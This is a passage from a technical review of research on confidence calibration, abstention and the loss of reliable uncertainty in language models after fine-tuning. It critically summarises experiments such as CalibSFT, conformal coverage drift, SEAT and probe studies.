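To solve this, Wang and colleagues widen the range before reinforcement learning begins, with a round of SFT they call CalibSFT. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model got 30 of 50 right, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers 30%. The average target is still 60%, which reflects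 the question's overall difficulty, but matching the targets also requires the model to detect signs that a particular answer is wrong.

Without rebalancing, 61% of these targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model is always right or always wrong on many questions. The researchers therefore sample the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples, but it learns reasoning only from the correct ones so that it doesn't learn to repeat its own mistakes.

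They trained on math and tested Qwen3-8B on eight math datasets and eight datasets of general questions:

| Training | Math ECE | Math AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

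Using CalibSFT before RLCR gave the best result in every column. Adding CalibSFT before each of the four other calibration rewards tested, including the one from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also improved ECE and AUROC, and average accuracy rose slightly. On its own, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on general questions by lowering the model's confidence overall, but it made that confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

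The table also weakens one of Wang and colleagues' claims. They report that AUROC did not improve while they trained the model with RLCR, and they attribute this to the narrow range of confidence values. But on the math benchmarks, AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after it. A narrow starting range therefore seems to limit what a model can learn through reinforcement learning, but not to prevent learning entirely.

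This is another possible reason model families differ. Two developers could use the same reward and end up with differently calibrated models if only one started from a model that already expressed doubt.

### What a model learns when it learns its own accuracy

Calibration on new subjects improved in these experiments, but it was always worse than on the training task. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches. They trained ten fairly small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model trained on some branches of medicine had to predict its accuracy on others.

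Yax and colleagues trained an adapter and a probe to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option for each question. The probe is a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1. The adapted model could no longer answer questions, so it worked as a separate predictor of the original model's accuracy.

The training appeared to work. Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterward, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on unseen topics was 0.73. The first figure comes from stated percentages and the second from a probe, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement held for every model and dataset.

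Yax and colleagues then asked whether the models were predicting their accuracy or something that usually goes along with it. The likeliest candidate was output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. For a question with $M$ options, it is

$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. It is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model puts everything on one option. Consistency and accuracy come apart when a model is reliably wrong. If it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

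On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions were good where the model was usually right but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

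Yax and colleagues evaluated every trained model on every dataset to test whether mistakes are simply easier to recognize in arithmetic. They subtracted the predictions' correlation with consistency from their correlation with accuracy, so a positive number means that predictions followed accuracy more closely. For models trained on arithmetic, the difference was +0.23 on arithmetic but −0.14 on academic and medical questions. For models trained on academic or medical questions, it was −0.13 across all the datasets, including arithmetic. Testing a model on arithmetic therefore wasn't enough to produce accurate predictions without also training it on arithmetic.

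Whether the predictions follow accuracy or consistency seems to depend on how far a question is from the training data. The arithmetic topics resemble each other, and the held-out problems fall between easier and harder ones in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is quite unlike most other branches of medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the more the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. The models also learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and this ability stayed limited to questions similar to the training data.

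Yax and colleagues compare these two abilities to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can always detect how settled it is on an answer, whatever the subject. But it can learn that it tends to be wrong about a topic only by seeing its results on that topic, as an outside observer would. Models are more often right when they are settled on an answer, so consistency is still a useful signal. However, it can't reveal a false belief that the model holds firmly, and users need warnings about these errors most. A hospital that wants such warnings would have to include its own kinds of questions in the calibration training.

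This finding comes from fairly small models, stored in four bits, that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Reasoning first might expose a contradiction and reveal some of a model's firm mistakes. The differences between correlations are also modest outside arithmetic, so the models may well use both signals to some extent.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly, measured how often answers with a given level of agreement were right, and used that accuracy as the target for the model's stated confidence. On grade-school math, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The models also improved on law and medicine,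 though by less.

But training a model to put a number on its confidence did not reliably make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on the choice did not reliably improve the numbers. If the models had acquired a general sense of their own limits, it should have helped with both tasks. Training on both together worked better, which suggests that developers should train for each way they plan to use a model's confidence.

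### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know," but it may learn to decline more often without learning when to decline. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models received five passages from an old copy of the game's wiki. They could answer 700 of the questions from the passages or their own knowledge, while the other 300 concerned features added to the game later. One of these was how much protection copper horse armor gives, although the old wiki covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

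One study compared three models trained to abstain with the Qwen2.5 assistants they came from. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained on preferences, and Abstain-R1 3B with reinforcement learning. Trust-Align 3B correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7B version showed the same pattern.

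Whether Trust-Align 3B declined a question was only loosely related to the question's difficulty. The original model scored 43% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, which implies a score of about 57% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B attempted.

Abstain-R1 did better, declining 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 73.1% of the answerable ones. Much of this came from its prompt. With the same prompt and no extra training, the original model declined 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google did not train specifically for this, declined as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 and attempted more of the answerable ones (78.7%). Thakur and colleagues conclude that training models to abstain shifts the balance between declining and answering but doesn't improve the trade-off itself.

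The test is somewhat unfair to the trained models. Trust-Align had learned to answer only from the supplied passages, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory, and Abstain-R1 had trained without any passages. But Trust-Align declined more than half of the answerable questions, and its training to rely on the passages can't account for that, because the search system found the relevant passage for 91% of those questions. The result fits the other evidence that training changes how much confidence a model expresses more easily than it improves the model's judgment about individual answers.

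### Does trained calibration survive later training?

No published study appears to test the most practical question, whether calibration training survives later unrelated training. Such a test would train a model to be calibrated, fine-tune it on something else with an ordinary objective, and measure its confidence again.

The closest test of whether calibration survives further training is an experiment in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), which trained models first to use software tools and then to answer science questions. After the second round, a model trained with a form of on-policy distillation designed to preserve earlier skills was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. A model also trained to state confidences matching its actual success rate had an ECE of 0.126 and about the same accuracy. But this calibration training seems to have continued through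 the second round, so the lower ECE doesn't show that calibration from the first round would have lasted without it.

Calibration gained through training may not survive later fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary SFT worsened the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points in one case. *SEAT* (2025) and *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that models can also stop abstaining after fine-tuning on new facts or domains. The models in the Brier score test had no special calibration training beforehand, and such training might make confidence either more or less robust to fine-tuning. Until someone tests this, developers can't assume that a well-calibrated model will stay well calibrated after customers fine-tune it.

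## Fine-tuning experiments: what happens when a finished model is adapted

Most research on fine-tuning a model for one task after another examines whether the model still gets the earlier tasks right. Shihab and colleagues also checked whether its confidence on those tasks was still reliable, and found that it often became unreliable before accuracy fell.

### A threshold that goes out of date

The researchers fine-tuned five models: Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 1 billion and 8 billion, and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on eight sequences of tasks. One sequence consisted of six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, starting with classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Other sequences moved from general questions to legal or medical ones, from easy exam questions to hard ones, or from one news topic to another. The researchers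 trained small adapters using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, with three passes through 10,000 examples per task.

Before this training, the researchers fitted a conformal threshold for each task, aiming for 90% coverage, and they kept those thresholds as the model changed. On the seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, the models lost on average 3.4 times as much coverage as accuracy. (The average losses in the paper, 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 of accuracy, imply a ratio closer to 3.8.) In the worst case that Shihab and colleagues highlight, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, so the sets of kept answers missed the right one 39% of the time instead of the intended rate of about 10%. The model's accuracy stayed within three points of where it began, so someone monitoring only accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem.

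The drop can also be sudden. After Pythia-1.4B was trained on film reviews, its coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy changed by only two points. MNLI is an unrelated task in which the model judges whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral about another.

Coverage can fall this way because it depends on the probability of the right answer, even when that answer isn't the model's favorite. Suppose the threshold keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%, and the right answer is A:

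| | A (right) | B | C | Options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25% | 60% | 15% | A and B |
| After fine-tuning | 10% | 85% | 5% | B |

The model picks B both times, so its accuracy doesn't change. But A is no longer in the set.

To test this explanation, Shihab and colleagues looked at every task and training step in Pythia-1.4B's GLUE run. Changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variance in coverage changes. Shifts in the scores, meaning the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the right answers, explained 89%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Let $F(t)$ be the share of questions whose right answer has a score of at most $t$. Coverage with a threshold $q$ is then $F(q)$, and

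$$|F_{\text{after}}(q)-F_{\text{before}}(q)|\;\le\;\max_t\,|F_{\text{after}}(t)-F_{\text{before}}(t)|$$

The left side is the change in coverage, and the right side is the researchers' measure of how far the scores shifted. Coverage can't change by more than this measure, so some of the correlation is built in. The 18% is more informative because it means stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable coverage.

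Llama-3 8B lost more coverage than Llama-3 1B (24.6 points versus 17.6), although it lost less accuracy. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate probability more, so a small change in the weights moves the scores further. The Pythia models don't fit this explanation, since the smaller one lost more coverage (20.7 points versus 17.9).

### Repairing the threshold

The researchers compared several repairs on Llama-3 8B, using a sequence that mixed legal questions, exam questions and news.

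| Repair | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| None (old threshold) | 33.1 |
| One new threshold, from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold, from all tasks' examples | 5.6 |
| New threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| New threshold for each task, 1,000 examples each | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling adjusts the model's overall confidence but doesn't guarantee any particular coverage. A single threshold for all tasks can reach 90% coverage on average while giving 96% on one task and 84% on another. Separate thresholds avoid this and need only 200 labeled examples per task, provided the developer keeps those examples out of training and rescores them with the new model. The remaining loss of 1.8 points is about what you'd expect by chance, since a threshold fitted on 200 examples typically gives coverage within about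 two points of the target.

Ten methods designed to prevent forgetting, tried on the same sequence, protected coverage much less than accuracy. Replaying 5% of the old training examples cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but the model still lost 22.8 points of coverage.

Shihab and colleagues conclude that the old threshold is the problem and that the model has not irreparably lost ability. Refitting the threshold can't establish this, because it restores coverage even for a model that guesses, by keeping more options in each set. The paper doesn't report how large the sets became, which one would need to know to judge whether the model's confidence is as useful as before.

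### How far the result goes

The most dramatic example is also one of the weakest, because Pythia-1.4B had little accuracy to lose. It started at 30% on MNLI, where random guessing would get 33%. A model that guesses among three options needs to keep about 2.6 of them on average to reach a coverage of 0.87, and about one to reach 0.34. Fine-tuning on film reviews may therefore have shrunk the sets from nearly every option to about one without damaging any real ability to judge the sentences. The model also started below chance on QNLI, another GLUE task, with 39% accuracy on two options.

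The paper also contains inconsistencies. In the Pythia-1.4B run it shows in detail, average coverage was back at about 0.93 after the last task, yet the summary reports an average loss of 15 points for that model and sequence over three runs. According to one table, refitting the thresholds cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.9, which is impossible if only the thresholds changed. The overall pattern is plausible, because a threshold set before the weights change is not guaranteed to hold afterward, but the exact ratio of 3.4 needs replication.

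Losing coverage is also different from becoming miscalibrated. If a model is 60% confident in its answers and right 80% of the time, fine-tuning that raises its confidence to 80% would make it better calibrated. It would also leave less probability for the other options, so a threshold set before fine-tuning could exclude right answers that aren't the model's first choice. The measured loss of coverage shows that the scores changed, but determining whether calibration improved or worsened requires ECE.

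Shihab and colleagues tested open-ended answers in only one sequence, in which models wrote 32 programs for each coding problem. A problem counted as covered if at least one program kept by the threshold passed the tests. Llama-3 8B's coverage fell by 25 points, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this measure of coverage.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers longer answers more fully. It tests twelve confidence scores on six models before and after SFT on translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension or grade-school math. It measures how well each score ranks outputs by quality, so the results concern discrimination. Ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104, and the paper concludes that one can't predict the direction of the change.

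That even split may come from an error in how entropy was scored. Two of the twelve scores are average token probability, which is high when a model is confident, and average token entropy, which is high when it is unsure. For BART, a small older model, the ranking measure changed by +0.626 on reading comprehension with token probability and by −0.638 with entropy. The two scores also changed in opposite directions for the other models and tasks. This would happen if the calculation had treated high entropy as high confidence, because every improvement in one score would then count as a deterioration in the other. Token probability alone ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 cases, and four of the five exceptions were on math. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the models' outputs before fine-tuning were often not real attempts at the task.

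In the same experiments, token probabilities tended to rise as training continued, whether or not the answers improved. This result doesn't depend on entropy. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident but less accurate on 51% of the reading questions, and less confident but more accurate on only 12%.

### Familiar examples and overconfidence

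In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for the training examples that cause this overconfidence. They sampled Llama 3 8B's answers to OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and separated the questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

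Models trained on more known questions had a higher ECE in their answer probabilities. When the model trained on known questions, its test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training on unknown questions also gave better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps compared with 0.77 for known questions. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in ECE in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and when they updated all of Llama 3 8B's weights instead of training adapters.

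Log loss helps explain why. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 90%, its loss on that example is 0.105, and raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss to 0.010 without changing the answer. If it gives the right answer only 10%, the loss is 2.303, and the model can't reduce it very far without changing its answer. Training on familiar examples therefore keeps raising confidence after the model has nothing left to learn from them, which is the kind of overfitting that the theory of log loss predicts.

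Unknown questions may also help for another reason. In a multiple-choice test, they are questions on which the model prefers a wrong option, so training on them may teach the model that its first choice is unreliable. This would reduce overconfidence even if the model learned no new science. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Deleting familiar examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. Removing 25% of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Fine-tuning can also lower confidence as well as raise it. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that LoRA training on Arabic made the previously well-calibrated Qwen3-4B-Instruct spread its probability more evenly across answers and barely improved its accuracy.

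### New facts and more mistakes

Even if new knowledge improves calibration, an older experiment shows that fine-tuning only on things the model doesn't know can do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set, counting a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across many prompts and samples.

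The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the harm appeared only as it learned them. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy on new test questions was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and 38.8% after 50 passes. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%. The harm also extended to types of question that weren't in the training set.

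Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training the model on answers it had no basis for taught it to give such answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) points to a different cause. It reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When half the facts in the fine-tuning data were new to the models, accuracy on facts they already knew but weren't trained on fell by about 15 points from its peak. When none were new, accuracy stayed stable.

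Kaplan and colleagues then taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. If the models were only learning to guess, both should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make a model give the wrong country for Milan.

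In a follow-up with 10,000 new facts, they replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. The more a name's internal representation resembled those of real cities before training, the more the model forgot:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
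| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |

This is good evidence about why models get facts wrong after fine-tuning. Neither paper measured how confident the models were in their new mistakes.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning on new facts can also stop a model from declining to answer. *SEAT* tested the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which reliably said they didn't know when asked about invented things such as an imaginary sport. It fine-tuned the models on fictional contracts, fictional authors or recent news until they had memorized almost all of the material, then asked them 187 questions about other invented things.

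When the researchers updated all the weights, neither model gave any response that human raters accepted as an admission of ignorance, whichever dataset it had trained on. With LoRA, the raters accepted between 0% and about 15% of responses. For example, the researchers asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer was Pope Francis, who died after Llama's pretraining. The original model said it was not aware of any such announcement, but the LoRA version answered "Ringo Starr's."

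The human raters accepted a refusal only if it engaged with the particular question. This strictness doesn't explain the collapse, because a simple search for phrases admitting ignorance also found none after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data gave a direct answer to every question, and this format alone might have taught the models never to decline. Testing that would require fine-tuning them in the same format on facts they already knew, which the paper does not report. A model that never admits ignorance may also still have some internal information about what it knows.

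### Why these findings don't contradict each other

The experiments measured different things:

| Source | What it measured | After training on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Match between answer probability and accuracy | Better than after training on known facts |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Accuracy on other facts | Worse with long training |
| *SEAT* | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Almost gone |

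All three can be true of one model. Suppose that before fine-tuning, its average answer probability is 90% and it is right 75% of the time. Afterwards, both figures are 65%. Its confidence now matches its accuracy, so it is better calibrated, even though it makes more mistakes. If it also used to say "I don't know" to some questions and now answers all of them, a test that scores only answer probabilities won't detect that change.

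The training also differed. Wang and colleagues' main test used multiple-choice science questions, where learning one answer may help with another. Gekhman and colleagues used isolated facts, where learning one rarely helps with another, and found most of the harm after many passes through the data. None of these experiments measured answer probability, accuracy on old facts and abstention in the same training runs, which would be the best way to see how they change together.

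Fine-tuning can also make stated confidence less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that after Qwen3-4B learned facts about fictional authors, its Brier score on TruthfulQA rose by 14.7 points and its accuracy fell by 13.9 points. If a model always states 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate, so the extra mistakes alone would account for nearly all of the rise. Qwen3-4B's stated confidence may just have stayed high while it got more answers wrong.

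### Limiting the harm

Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, penalizes overconfidence only on training examples that are already familiar to the model, using label smoothing or a similar technique. It classifies an example as familiar if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off, which it updates as the model learns. With label smoothing, CogCalib gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 0.025 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.112 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.099 after temperature scaling, and accuracy was slightly higher. Applying label smoothing to every example lowered accuracy, because the model needs to learn fully from the unfamiliar ones.

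The benefit was smaller on subjects further from the training data. On psychology questions, the same model's ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.148, which is still poor. A different penalty, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more options, reduced ECE to 0.095.

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) also propose label smoothing as a remedy for overconfidence after instruction tuning, but they identify settings where it helps much less. They link this to how overconfident a model can become, which depends on the size of its vocabulary and of its internal vectors.

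Another approach is to mix in examples of the behavior one wants to keep. In the *SEAT* experiments, when the training data included questions that the model should decline, the model still admitted ignorance in an acceptable way on 49% to 81% of the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues relabeled the unknown half of their training set with "I don't know." The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. However, it answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

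Developers can also restrict how much fine-tuning changes the model, as *SEAT* does. It freezes 80% of the weights, chosen at random. It also replaces the names in the training examples with made-up ones and penalizes the model if its predictions for these altered examples move away from the original model's. A model learning about one fictional company, for instance, should still respond to an unfamiliar company as it did before. When Llama learned the fictional contracts, freezing alone preserved 81% of its admissions of ignorance, the penalty alone 63%, and the two together 95%. The models still learned the new facts almost perfectly and answered ordinary factual questions, so they weren't refusing everything.

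Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect old facts. They trained the model briefly on facts it already knew, saved a copy, and then penalized the model for departing from that copy's predictions while it learned new facts. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. If the model needs to learn a task but no new facts, a simpler option is to update only its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. This preserved the old facts about as well, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

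*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* takes smaller training steps when the model finds the examples hard. A mathematical bound in the paper suggests that the forgetting caused by each step grows with the step size times the square root of the current loss. The method keeps that product constant:

$$\text{step size}=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\text{current loss}}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much change to allow. If the loss is four times as high, the step is half as large. Qwen3-4B learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning (83.3% accuracy compared with 83.5%), and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 2.6 points instead of 13.9. But the Brier score of its stated confidence still rose by 9.1 points, which is too much for the lost accuracy alone to explain if the model had simply kept claiming to be certain. LoRA gave no protection here, with a rise of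 14.9 points. The smallest rise, 1.9 points, came from a method that ignores the hardest tokens, and the model had then learned almost nothing new.

None of these methods makes an old conformal threshold valid again, but developers can refit the threshold after training with any of them. When Shihab and colleagues added refitting to each of the ten methods for reducing forgetting, coverage came within two points of the target every time.

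## Evidence from inside the model: what fine-tuning leaves intact

A fine-tuned model that no longer says "I don't know" may have lost the information it needs to recognize its limits, or it may still have that information but no longer act on it. In the second case, a developer might be able to restore the old behavior with little effort. The model's answers can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can refitting a conformal threshold, which restores coverage in both. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activations.

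Their main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, $h$, for every token. The probe learns one weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{unanswerable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

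Researchers run labeled questions through the model, find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and test the resulting probe on new questions. The probe is too simple to compute much, so if it succeeds, the activations must already separate the two groups.

### A habit that returns in 60 steps

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA. The model became much less likely to admit ignorance on FalseQA, a test that includes questions with false premises. They then trained it on examples that teach a model to answer "I don't know," and only 60 gradient steps (updates to the weights) restored much of its earlier tendency to admit ignorance.

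Linear probes trained on the fine-tuned model's activations separated FalseQA's answerable and unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining. Shi and colleagues call the original a "base" model, but it is the Instruct version, so the experiment concerns downstream fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves a model's awareness of its limits intact and damages only its ability to express that awareness.

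This led them to a targeted repair. Using 128 examples that test honesty and 128 from the new task, they measure how sensitive the model's loss on each set is to each neuron's weights. They then rank the neurons by

$$r=s_{\text{honesty}}\,\ln\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron with a sensitivity of 4 for honesty and 1 for the task scores 5.5, while one with a sensitivity of 4 for both scores zero. The method selects the top-scoring half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It resets the weights of these neurons, about 20% of all weights, to their values before fine-tuning. A final correction helps the restored neurons work with the rest of the fine-tuned network.

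According to the paper's abstract, the repair recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but it is unclear what this percentage measures. The main results omit the original model's scores, so readers can't tell how much honesty the model had lost. The repair raised the average F1 score on five honesty tests from 52.0 to 72.8 for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, and from 57.2 to 73.0 for the model fine-tuned on medical questions. Those are relative gains of 40% and 28%, so the 33.25% may be an average improvement over the fine-tuned models instead of a share of the loss. The repair barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, from 30.7% to 30.3%.

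F1 is also a generous measure here. It combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines all of them scores 67. Shi and colleagues also report the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, and together the two measures imply both rates. These are the implied rates for their test on nonexistent concepts, assuming equal numbers of each type of question:

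| Version | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 24% | 10% |
| Then retrained to say "I don't know" | 98% | 89% |
| Repaired by restoring neurons | 82% | 46% |

On this test, retraining mostly taught the model to decline nearly everything, while the repair was more selective. Across all five tests, the repair widened the refusal gap by an average of 12 points, compared with 2 for retraining. But both methods narrowed the gap on FalseQA, the test used for the probe results.

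Another possible explanation for the quick recovery is that declining is easy to teach. One could test this by giving the same 60 steps of training to a model that had never learned to admit ignorance. If that model learned to decline just as quickly, the speed of the recovery would not be evidence of a hidden ability.

The repair's success isn't good evidence of one either, because the repair copies weights from the original model and could be putting lost information back. The selected neurons also don't seem to be the only ones that matter. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons, with the final correction, produced about half the improvement in the refusal gap.

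### What the probes may be detecting

The probes may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about fish could still tell that "Why do fish ride bicycles?" is an odd question, and a probe could likewise learn to recognize odd combinations of words. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA is unlikely to stop a model from representing how a question is worded, so a probe that relied on wording would also keep working afterward.

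*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests how much of the probes' success could come from the wording of the questions. On SelfAware, a common test of whether models recognize unanswerable questions, probes trained on the activations of five assistants with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier given only the words in each question reached 0.87. Wagner then used CREPE, a set of questions from Reddit users, some of which rest on false premises. Questions with and without false premises are worded much more alike than the two groups in SelfAware, and the word-based classifier fell to 0.59. The probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.78. The activations contain information beyond wording, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

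The answerability signal was also nearly useless for predicting mistakes. In Gemma 2 2B, unanswerable questions had an average score of −0.90 on Wagner's scale. Answerable questions averaged 0.90 when the model got them right and 0.86 when it got them wrong. This is a serious problem for Shi and colleagues' conclusion. A question with a false premise is unanswerable for everyone, but a model that knows its limits can also tell which ordinary questions it is likely to get wrong. Their probes could have stayed accurate even if fine-tuning had destroyed the model's ability to predict its own mistakes.

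Probes trained to predict a model's errors can also rely on shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has only learned to recognize history questions would wrongly predict that the model can't answer questions about him.

Even a real internal signal of truth may depend on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Performance fell as the researchers added typos, rearranged sentences or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop wasn't just due to old probes failing to transfer.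 A signal that survives fine-tuning when measured on neatly written test questions may therefore be weaker on the questions people actually type.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the activations and see whether its behavior changes, a method called activation steering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activations on 25 high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

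This is good evidence that something related to confidence influences abstention. However, Kumaran and colleagues chose the examples by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstention option. The direction they found may therefore represent a tendency to abstain as well as uncertainty about the answer.

The choice of examples also affects steering. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) derived directions from pairs of questions that differ in a single detail, such as asking who wrote a real novel and who wrote an invented one. Steering Qwen3-4B with these directions changed its abstention rate more than steering with directions from separately collected sets of questions. This suggests that the separate sets also differed in irrelevant ways, which is a risk for probes too.

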